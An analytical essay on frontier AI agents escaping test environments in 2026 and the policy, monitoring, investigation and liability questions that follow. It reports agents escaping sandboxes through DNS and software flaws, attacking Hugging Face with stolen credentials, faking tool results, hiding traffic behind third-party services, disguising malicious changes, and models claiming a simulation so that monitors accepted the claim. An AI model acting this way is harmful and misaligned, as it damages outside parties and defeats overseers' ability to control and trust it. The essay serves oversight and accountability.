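Models may also detect that a test environment is simulated. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation and found that Mythos 5 committed a severely harmful act in about 80% of attempts, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the two newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, and Anthropic is cautious about how far the figures apply to the real world. Using a real connection does not remove this problem, because Mythos 5 kept stating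 that it was in a simulation while it attacked real companies.

Closed tests can still measure a lot. To assess the hacking ability of Astra, its next flagship model, OpenAI had experts test it on a hardened browser and operating system, both of which a tester can install on its own machines. Astra found unknown flaws in both and built working attacks from them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also describes a closed test of behaviour, based on the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with bait placed in the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without production safeguards, went for the bait in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. The case for using strangers' servers to test technical skill is therefore weak. It is stronger for testing long campaigns and attempts to manipulate people, though these tests could also harm strangers the most.

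Proposals made after the summer mostly keep the internet connection closed. Anthropic allows exceptions for its unreleased models only after working with the evaluator to find out whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that strays from its declared scope. Irregular says it is developing new standards with other security companies. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes moving internal training and evaluation into an "offline world". Internal services must still supply what agents used to fetch from the internet, and the July escape began at one such service.

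Federico Charosky, founder of the security firm Quorum Cyber, told Bloomberg that models are already being tested on the internet, intentionally or not, and that the damage is done. That is a good reason to look for the victims, but it does not justify harming more people. A more promising compromise would connect the closed network to a short list of real sites whose owners have agreed to take part, and pay people to play the maintainers and moderators. The owners' agreement is essential because a site that looks harmless may not be. OpenAI had tried to restrict agents to reading web pages, but old wiki software let them make 13,000 edits.

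### What developers stopped, and how they restarted

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began reviewing old transcripts. OpenAI had just halted research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and it then decided for each workload whether it could resume. In August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns.

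| Developer | What it stopped | When it resumed | On what terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internal cyber evaluations | After a brief pause | Real-time blocking of escape attempts; stronger isolation for high-risk sandboxes |
| Anthropic | External cyber evaluations of unreleased models | By 31 August, after several weeks | Evaluators commit to the new conditions |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Mostly by 31 August | A similar classifier; some environments still awaited manual review or a better classifier |
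| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | After two weeks | Hardened research environments and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | 28 August | Smaller runs first; new safety and security requirements |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, after an escape on 20 September | 1 October | Repairs to flaws that its own agents had found; no internet access |

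In the September incident, a research model in training gained limited internet access by using an error in the settings of the domain name system, which translates web addresses into network addresses. This happened 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run under requirements meant to keep a single failure from opening a route to the internet. Whether or not the incident involved that run, the new requirements had not made OpenAI's research systems as secure as it believed.

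Before the next restart, OpenAI tested its security more thoroughly by setting teams of agents to break out of its research environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents used unknown flaws in open-source software and badly configured services to escape sandboxes and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the problems they found. It then said only that it had not found a route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

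Nobody outside OpenAI had to agree that it was ready to restart. METR and Redwood Research had separately found weaknesses in its internal systems, and The Straits Times reported that neither had verified the repairs. OpenAI also didn't need outside agreement for the August restart or the one on 7 July, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. A developer that pauses voluntarily deserves credit, but it also decides when to resume, while an expensive computing cluster sits idle.

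By November OpenAI had turned its temporary restriction into a policy. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that, given the current state of alignment, monitoring and internet security, the responsible approach is to train frontier models without live internet access. Models must also pass a safety review before they move from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI imposed the internet restriction on itself and could lift it whenever it judged that circumstances had changed.

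At the start of December the debate was about extending such limits to all developers. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared standards that would require a developer to show it has adequate safeguards whenever its models are about to pass a set capability level. They would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, though OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can't easily compare their scores. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the thresholds. Anthropic had delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any incident.

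### Safety cases

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to release.

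In a safety case, a developer has to explain why its precautions are enough, whereas a checklist only records whether engineers took them. For a training run, the main claim might be that no agent can affect a system outside the cluster. The developer would divide this into smaller claims, such as that the sandbox holds and that staff will stop the run in time if it doesn't, and would support each with evidence such as failed escape attempts and timed drills. A reviewer can then challenge the weakest part of the argument. If a safety case had been required before the restart on 7 July, somebody at OpenAI would have had to write down why agents that had just taken over the package server would not do it again.

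OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

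The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the documentation required by the guidelines should cover cleaning up tasks that reward cheating, limiting how often a model may recognise that it is being tested, and attacking every service the model could access. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* describes the approval process, in which several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review the safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. Those in charge of the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

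The vetoes are the best part of the proposal, since one worried person could stop a run without persuading the others. But everyone who holds one works for OpenAI. The evidence will also tend to consist of failed escape attempts, and a more persistent attacker may succeed where earlier ones did not, as the September break-outs showed. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubted the proposal would be enough but thought it would be "miles ahead" of current practice if OpenAI carried it out in full.

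A more serious problem is that the guidelines apply to reinforcement learning, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking an evaluation. Read literally, the proposal would not have required a safety case for the most harmful test of the year. Extending it to evaluations that use tools would be easy, because much of the evidence about the sandbox would apply to both training and evaluations.

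### What the law reaches before release

Most AI law starts to apply at release. Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development work on AI systems and models that are not yet on the market or in service. Other EU law still applies to that work, so data-protection rules still cover a tester whose agent copies personal data. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

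Articles 60 and 61 set the terms for such tests when they involve high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants. A national authority must approve the company's test plan, although in many cases 30 days without a reply count as approval. The test may last six months and be extended once for up to six more. Participants give informed consent after learning the test's purpose, length and possible inconvenience to them, and they can withdraw at any time. The company must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

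The Act's rules on real-world testing hardly fit an escaped agent. The Act defines such testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. OpenAI meant its evaluation to stay inside a simulation. It could argue that an accident does not turn a laboratory test into a real-world one, and the Act's wording supports this. A regulator might answer that the exclusion should end once agents act on real systems, even if nobody planned for them to do so.

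Even if the regulator won, little would change. An experimental general-purpose model does not become a high-risk system under the Act merely because it can hack. The Act requires consent only from "subjects", meaning natural persons who participate in the test. Hugging Face is a company and the German wiki's moderator did not participate, so neither is a subject. A tester also cannot ask for consent to an escape that it did not foresee.

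AISI's live-internet runs come closer, because AISI opened the connection on purpose. An evaluator in the EU that did the same would find it hard to claim the exclusion. But the consent rules mainly protect people who volunteer for a test. They would still not cover the maintainer, the person most exposed, because the maintainer had not joined the test and the model was not intended for hacking.

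Developers interpret their duties in a similar way. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its EU and Californian obligations, covers released models. It covers internal models only in some cases, where the risk is that a model gets around oversight.

Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* reports on the Stop Rogue AI Act, a US bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler. It would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) a year to write standards for organisations that deploy agents, including an inventory of those agents and tamper-proof logs of what they do. These records might help a victim find out whose agent had broken in. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would press companies bidding for federal contracts to meet them. The bill is mainly about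 using agents safely and sets no conditions for a developer's tests. In the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, the security company Palo Alto Networks praises it as a foundation for organisations to adopt agents.

Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would go further. The Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading developers to shut down or slow a dangerous model, with penalties of up to $20 million per violation. This power would apply to activity already under way, so officials would first have to know about it. Reuters (2026) reported on a separate proposal for independent security audits of the most powerful models. None of these bills creates a duty unless Congress passes it, and Axios noted that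 AI bills had made little headway in that session.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has no legal force either. President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but it is voluntary. A company that broke it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure. OpenAI itself has called for mandatory national safety rules based on what a model can do (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

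### Would strict limits backfire?

Strict limits might push risky tests towards less careful people. This can certainly happen with open-weight models, since nobody can make their users set up a sandbox. With unreleased frontier models, the developer controls access and can deny it to an evaluator that rejects the conditions. A developer could still move its own tests to a more lenient country. Lawmakers could reduce the incentive to move by applying the rules to the company and its sales in their market, wherever its servers are.

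The same objection is also made about competition. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, arguing that a careful developer that stops alone may just let others get ahead. OpenAI says its own pause was costly and that it could not tell whether its rivals were applying comparable standards. Yet both companies stopped important work on their own in the summer, and both continued to compete. The argument is strong against a year-long halt but rather weak against a checklist or an 11-day pause. Shared rules would weaken it further, and thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027.

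Another objection is that limits leave dangerous abilities unmeasured, so that criminals discover them first. Closed tests give usable results for most hacking skills, but some uncertainty will remain about long campaigns and attacks on people. A developer can deal with this uncertainty by assuming that the model has the ability until there is evidence otherwise. OpenAI did much the same in August, when it required monitoring for every use of Astra with tools because the model *might* have reached the critical level. If a model turns out to be less capable than feared, its developer will have paid for some unnecessary precautions, whereas a live test would have put some of the risk on outsiders.

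## Who watches a test, and who checks what the developer reports?

Limits on a test are of little use if nobody notices when an agent breaks them. Live monitoring lets someone stop a run before it does more harm, while records let someone work out, weeks or months later, what the agents did and to whom. OpenAI's records were good enough to reconstruct most of the attack on Hugging Face, but its monitoring did not stop the attack.

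### What monitoring and records need

Live monitoring has to be fast, and it can tolerate some mistakes, because a false alarm usually does no more than interrupt a run. Someone must be available at any hour to receive the alert, understand it, and stop the run, with the authority to do so without first persuading the team that wants the result. Staff must also know everywhere the model is running. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind the attack. It later found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

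Records can be slower, but they must be complete, and each entry should identify the agent that acted. An entry made under the shared login to OpenAI's package server did not by itself show which agent was responsible. The transcripts that Wijk and colleagues received gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those times with the time and computing power available. The researchers estimated them instead and checked their method against 20 actions for which OpenAI retrieved exact times. The estimates were good enough for studying how agents behaved over several days, but a victim trying to match a line in its own logs to one agent's command would need more precise times.

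Developers also have to keep records for a long time. In August, Anthropic discovered that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into a real system in January. If the company had deleted its transcripts after six months, the record of the break-in would have been gone. But the transcript of a break-in may contain stolen passwords or personal data, so keeping it can prolong the harm. The developer can reduce this problem by restricting access to the stolen material while keeping the record of what the agent did.

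Agents must not be able to edit the records either. The two main reports on the Hugging Face attack are hard to reconcile on this point. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool results affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Yet some of the transcripts OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues contained faked tool results. Both could be true if the graders and monitors use a different record, which an investigator would then want to see. It is probably safest to send a record of every action to a separate system the agent cannot reach.

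### The alert of 27 June

OpenAI's detection worked on 27 June, when responders traced the alert to the right evaluation and saw the agents' messages. The on-call staff still advised that the run could continue. Two days later, according to OpenAI's timeline, agents were running their own code on the package server.

Nobody seems to have put the warning signs together either. According to Axios, one of them came in May, when the internal team saw a message board. Someone who knew about both that and the June alert would have had good reason to think the problem was wider than a single hacking exercise.

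OpenAI now says that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. This probably made it easier for each team to assume that another was responsible. The company is writing a protocol that lists which behaviours staff must escalate and which teams must respond. It will also specify who may pause a run, cut off a system, tell affected parties and approve a restart. A clear rule about who decides might have changed the decision on 27 June, which a better scanning tool would not have done.

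There was also a technical gap, because OpenAI had used its software for reading models' chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts, mainly on internal coding work and much less on research runs. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company now monitors all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations of its frontier models. Some of the software looks for patterns in a model's internal activity. Other models then review the monitored model's reasoning and actions, and AI investigators can read the whole transcript before deciding whether to call a person.

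In OpenAI's replay of the July attack, this system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the replay itself, on an incident it already understood. A replay also cannot show whether the person who got the alert would have stopped the run, the step that failed in June. The September escape is better evidence because the system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began looking at the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still going. Automated monitors will still miss some dangerous behaviour and interrupt some harmless work.

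### Searching old runs

After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic went back through its own evaluations and urged other developers to do the same. To speed up the search, it used AI agents to check the roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet during a hacking test. It had missed another set of runs that were also connected. Anthropic noticed the omission in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, and found the January break-in among the missed runs. Preparing for outside review therefore improved Anthropic's own search before METR had investigated anything.

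Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

This is much stronger evidence than the first search, but finding four known incidents again is a fairly weak test. A search that misses a third of all such incidents would still have about a one-in-five chance of finding all four. The four also involved the same evaluation partner and the same kind of fault, so the search might do worse on other kinds. Anthropic could learn more by having an outsider hide invented incidents of several kinds among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds.

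OpenAI's review of about 50 petabytes is larger and slower. Information Age reports that it costs more than US$500,000 a day, so thirty days of searching costs more than $15 million, which few victims could afford to spend looking for an intruder. Sada El-Balad's *كارثة بـ500 ألف دولار يوميا.. OpenAI تنفق ثروة لكشف ما فعله وكلاؤها*, an Arabic article relaying The Guardian, cites OpenAI's estimate that one person would need about 66 million years to read the data if it were all English text.

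The review looks for cases where a model reached or changed a website, or handled passwords and other credentials. During the review, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had obtained non-public historical data on bushfires from a New South Wales government site. The review's criteria suit break-ins but seem less likely to catch an agent that only sends someone a misleading message, as one of AISI's agents did to the open-source maintainer.

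Searching this much data requires AI, but the developer's own models may accept the claims of the agent they are investigating. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run has finished. They would have missed the Mythos 5 case, the one that worried the company most, because they accepted the model's claim that its surroundings were simulated. People can make the same mistake. In July, Anthropic said its models appeared to attack real targets because they thought they were in a simulation. It later concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

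Wijk and colleagues had similar trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. The model reviewing the transcript did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers asked a second AI reviewer, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the change. The researchers' AI assistants also overlooked a large amount of data for one chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol was lying, but were not confident they would have noticed.

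A model from another company might not share these blind spots, though a developer may be reluctant to show it confidential transcripts. Simple keyword searches for outside addresses are also useful, because an agent's arguments can't change the results. Human reviewers should read a random sample of the transcripts the software clears, as well as the ones it flags.

### Why victims seldom notice

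Two of the organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. An agent that logs in with somebody's exposed password looks much like the account's owner. OpenAI's agents also used other companies' services as go-betweens, and each company along such a route sees only its own small part of the traffic. In one case, an agent had a public screenshot service open a page that fetched data from Hugging Face, then read the data off the image. The request would have appeared to come from the screenshot service. The AI Incident Database records that agents created nearly a million shortened web links for the attack.

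Even a victim that notices something has no access to the developer's transcripts, and governments are in much the same position. At the Australian hearing in October, OpenAI's Jason Kwon said the company had found no incidents involving Australian websites beyond those already public. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said it had found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems, "and we have looked." Both may well have been right, but the committee had little ability to check.

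Some outsiders can investigate an incident themselves. According to the AI Incident Database, researchers at Parse published a technical reconstruction of the Hugging Face attack in September. Outsiders can use work like this to check parts of a developer's account, but they need the developer's records to learn what the agents were trying to do or which victims nobody has found yet.

### METR and Redwood's investigation

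OpenAI gave three outside researchers some of those records. It chose the period they would study, 26 June to 13 July, and on 29 July it agreed with them on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the nature of the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour.

The agreed scope covered the attack itself reasonably well, but it left out the activity in May, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and repairs. It also left out whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, which was perhaps the most important question for outside parties, since OpenAI later notified more than 100 organisations.

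The researchers first planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but they returned for two more days early in August and another two in the middle of the month. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. That sample is useful for studying attackers, but it can't be used to estimate what proportion of the message board's users joined the attack. On the last visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, overlapping with the first set, which it had found through a simple search for use of the board. The researchers revised their report substantially after each return. For example, they had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but learned on the third visit that it was an agent's name, usually that of a coordinator that gave out hundreds of assignments.

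They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers and used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models, but took no payment. They could ask OpenAI for data, but they could not search its systems themselves or question the main model involved. OpenAI said it had withdrawn that model from its own researchers too.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning in the published report, compared with over 100 in the private version, and removed details of how the main model was trained and used. The researchers state that, apart from redactions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. This is a helpful safeguard because the marks show readers where important information may be missing.

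The researchers saw only one transcript from before OpenAI rebuilt the package server on 6 July, and had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps from the preceding days. They could not confirm that agents first took administrator control on 26 June. They thought it unlikely that agents had altered the message board's records, but could not rule it out, because OpenAI copied the records on 20 July, a day after agents had gained control of the system that stored them.

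The investigation was still worthwhile. It produced an explanation of the agents' motives that differed from OpenAI's, and OpenAI let the researchers publish it. But the researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outside reviewers, a pressure that any reviewer who needs another invitation will feel. They wrote that this concern affected some of their judgment calls during drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions.

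The written terms of Anthropic's agreement with METR look better. The agreement runs for eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. Both sides must agree to any extension, although Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

### Other ways to check

An invited investigation starts after the harm, and the developer can decline to invite anyone. Other arrangements deal with one or both of these weaknesses.

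| Arrangement | Independence | Access | Power to publish | Power to stop a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited investigation, as at OpenAI | Unpaid, but OpenAI chose the dates and had to agree to the questions | Selected records and interviews, after the event | Yes, subject to redaction | None |
| Evaluators embedded in the company | Depends on who pays and can dismiss them | Could be live and continuous | Depends on their contract | Only if the developer grants it |
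| Audits, as under Illinois's SB 315 | Depends on who chooses and pays the auditor | Potentially wide, but at intervals | Depends on what the rules let the auditor disclose | Little, since an audit mostly looks back |
| European Commission | Strong | Documents and the model itself, mainly for models on the EU market | Limited by its duty to protect confidential information | Can restrict a model's sale, but has a weak hold on earlier tests |
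| Record rights in evaluation contracts | The client checks its own supplier | Records of the client's own runs | Usually little | The client can withdraw its model |

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside the company while it builds and tests its models. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting them, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Their great advantage is that they can raise questions early. An embedded evaluator could have asked on 27 June why isolated agents were exchanging messages, a month before METR and Redwood arrived. To be effective, evaluators must receive the alerts and be able to take a concern outside the company if managers dismiss it. People who work beside a team every day may also come to share its deadlines and assumptions, so it would help to rotate evaluators and have someone other than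 the developer pay them.

Illinois's SB 315 relies on audits. Auditors are good at checking whether a company follows its own rules, such as how long it keeps logs or how quickly staff answer alerts. A company with poor rules can pass the audit and still be dangerous. An auditor at OpenAI in June might have found that on-call staff had investigated the alert promptly and recorded a decision. The auditor would have learned that the decision was bad only by asking what the agents were doing. Audits will protect outside parties much better if the auditor can pick test runs at random and read the transcripts.

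Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can investigate a general-purpose model without the provider's invitation. It can demand documents, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a provider that refuses access. It can also require the provider to restrict or withdraw the model. These powers are the strongest in the table, but they are designed for models on the market. The Act's exemption for research before release would give a developer grounds to resist an inquiry into an experimental model, and withdrawing a product does not stop an internal test.

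American prosecutors can also compel a company to produce records. Axios reported in August that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and that other states had asked it to preserve internal documents. A prosecutor can ask questions the company would never have agreed to answer, but may struggle to interpret a thousand very long transcripts. METR's researchers had the expertise but lacked the legal power, so authorities would investigate better if they hired people like them.

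Contracts can solve a narrower problem, which the tests linked to Irregular exposed. A commentary in SC Media points out that a client usually learns of a fault only if it affected the client's own test, even when many clients use the same infrastructure. It proposes that evaluators keep a dated record of every run, showing the version of the test environment, the actual network access, the intended targets, and the model and safeguards used. If the evaluator later finds a serious fault, even during another client's test, it would have to tell everyone whose runs used the faulty set-up. A client could also require the evaluator to check past runs for the fault and report the result.

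Anthropic had to work out for itself which runs had been connected to the internet, and it missed some at first. A reliable list from the evaluator might have led it to the January break-in sooner. The outside party benefits only indirectly, though, because the contract gives rights to the client. Both companies might prefer to keep quiet, so the contract should also require them to identify and warn anyone the test reached.

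None of these arrangements reliably lets an outsider stop a test that is going wrong. Granting that power has risks, because an outsider may misread an ordinary experiment, and a developer's staff may become less careful if they think someone else is responsible for stopping a run. A limited power would avoid most of these problems. An embedded evaluator could pause a run for, say, 24 hours, after which a named executive could restart it only by giving written reasons to the evaluator and a regulator. A mistaken pause would waste a day of computing. On 27 June, a pause would have given OpenAI a day to ask the team that had seen the message board in May.

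## Who is legally responsible when a test harms an outside party?

In a hypothetical case, an agent escapes from a test and breaks into a small payroll company in California. The company spends $180,000 on forensic specialists and staff overtime and $70,000 on rebuilding two servers, and it loses $50,000 in sales while it is offline. The developer admits that the agent was its own, and the company seeks to recover the full $300,000.

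The harmed company can't sue the agent, which is not a legal person. The developer also gains little by saying that the agent acted on its own. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that a leading summary of American agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. California has also had a statute on this since January 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes it as barring anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The developer may still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm or that something else caused it. Even with the statute, the harmed company needs a legal ground for its claim.

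### Negligence

At a discussion in Washington, Aaron Rieke, formerly of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said a negligence claim generally requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, an injury that the law recognises, and a causal link between the failure and the injury (Keith, 2026, *Panel*).

Duty is probably the easiest part to establish. People in California generally owe reasonable care to anyone they might foreseeably injure, even if they don't know who that will be. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and adds that OpenAI had been warning of AI-powered cyberattacks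 for nearly a decade. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself called the attack a "warning shot", a statement that anyone harmed by an agent after July 2026 can cite against the company.

American courts often decide whether a developer breached its duty by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would have prevented, multiplied by the probability of that harm. A developer that skipped the $50,000 sandbox check in the earlier example, which would have prevented $200,000 of expected harm, would be in breach by this standard. OpenAI's restart on 7 July, days after agents had taken over its package server, looks like a breach. An escape through a flaw that nobody knew about is much harder to call careless, unless the developer should have had a second barrier.

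A developer may also argue that everyone in the industry works the same way. OpenAI replied to Bonta that the suit singles it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab" (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Common practice is useful evidence of reasonable care, but it doesn't prove it. In 1932 a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for having no working radios to receive storm warnings. Few tugs carried them, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

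The payroll company must then show that the lapse caused its loss, which is simple enough once it has the developer's logs. The developer may argue that the agent got in with a password the company had left exposed, and a California jury can then reduce the award in proportion to the company's share of the blame.

The biggest obstacle to the company's claim is probably the kind of loss it suffered. Courts are reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss, meaning loss that does not result from injury to a person or damage to property. One careless act can cost thousands of people a little money each, and there is no obvious point at which to limit liability. After a long gas leak near Los Angeles that began in 2015, local businesses sued the gas company for lost trade. The California Supreme Court rejected their claim in 2019 because they had suffered neither injury nor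 property damage.

The payroll company has a stronger claim than those businesses because the agent was on the company's own machines. If the agent corrupted or deleted files, the company can call the $70,000 for the servers property damage and argue that its other losses followed from it, though courts disagree about whether data counts as property. If the agent only read files and copied passwords, that argument is harder to make, because the company spent most of its money confirming that nothing was broken. The company's customers would have a weaker claim still. A builder who couldn't pay his staff for two days because the payroll service was down is in much the same position as the shops near the gas leak.

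Congress could change this. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) describes a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that would let people sue AI developers in both negligence and strict liability for financial harm, as well as for injury and property damage.

### Strict liability

Under strict liability, the company would not have to prove that the developer was careless. The idea goes back to an English case of 1868, in which a mill owner had to pay when water from his new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine, although he had not been careless himself. American courts now apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting.

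Courts mostly use one of two legal tests from the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers that publishes summaries of the law. The older test weighs six factors: how likely harm is, how serious it would be, whether reasonable care can remove the risk, how common the activity is, whether it suits the place, and whether its value to the community outweighs the danger. The newer test requires that the activity create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of *physical* harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and that it not be in common use.

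AI tests fit parts of both. Very few organisations run frontier models with the safeguards off. Care does not seem to remove the risk, since a model got out of OpenAI's systems in September after weeks of work to keep models in. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) makes the related point that agents in general may do harm even when nobody has been grossly negligent in designing or using them.

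Against strict liability, the great majority of runs harm nobody, the known harm has been to data and money, and testing has obvious value to the community. A developer would also cite a well-known 1990 decision, in which a railway company claimed nearly $1 million for cleaning up a chemical that had leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to apply strict liability because careful maintenance would have prevented the leak, so negligence law could deal with it. He thought strict liability was useful where care is not enough and the better answer is to do the activity elsewhere or less often.

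Irregular's unnoticed internet connection is like the tank car, because an ordinary check would have found it. OpenAI's escapes through unknown software flaws are closer to the kind of accident strict liability is meant to cover. A court would probably refuse to call all AI testing abnormally dangerous, and rightly, because a test on a closed network endangers nobody outside. The argument for calling hacking tests abnormally dangerous is much stronger when they run without safeguards and with some route to the internet. Even then, the payroll company's loss is not physical harm in any ordinary sense.

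### Laws against hacking

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a victim sue if it has lost at least $5,000. Losses include the cost of responding to an intrusion, assessing the damage and restoring the system, along with revenue lost while the service was down. The payroll company's $300,000 loss fits this definition almost exactly.

But the Act covers someone who *intentionally* accesses a computer without authorisation. A developer that doesn't know its agent has left the sandbox can hardly intend it to access a payroll company's computers. The Act also excludes civil claims for the negligent design of software, so the payroll company can't instead sue under it because the developer built the agent badly.

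California's own hacking law requires that the defendant acted "knowingly and without permission". On 29 September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI under this law over the Hugging Face intrusion. LASST alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). By 5 July OpenAI did know that agents had taken over one of its own servers. This is good evidence that it was reckless to restart, but weaker evidence that it knew agents were entering Hugging Face on 11 July. OpenAI says it worked that out nine days later. The statute against blaming the AI removes an excuse, but it does not prove what anyone at OpenAI knew.

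Treating the agent as a tool may leave the victim with a weaker claim than if a person had done the same thing. Agents at Hugging Face wrote that the attack was out of scope and then joined it. If human testers had done that in the course of their work, a court might well have made their employer pay damages. But a tool has no intentions that a court could attribute to its owner.

People whom agents only pester have weaker grounds to sue. In 2003 the California Supreme Court rejected Intel's claim against a former employee who had sent mass emails to its staff, because the emails had not damaged or slowed its computers, even though the staff had lost time over them. The German wiki's moderator lost time in much the same way.

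### Product liability

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product, often without proof of carelessness. Haykel notes that American courts have usually treated software as a service, which puts it outside these rules. This is starting to change. Dickinson Wright points to a 2025 Florida decision that let product liability claims against a chatbot company go ahead. The AI LEAD Act, a bill, would classify AI systems as products, according to Senator Hawley's office (*Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*).

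None of this would help the payroll company much, because product liability generally applies to products a business has sold or distributed, and the developer has done neither with a model under internal test.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI, and applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and can sometimes presume a defect, so a claimant no longer has to prove every technical detail.

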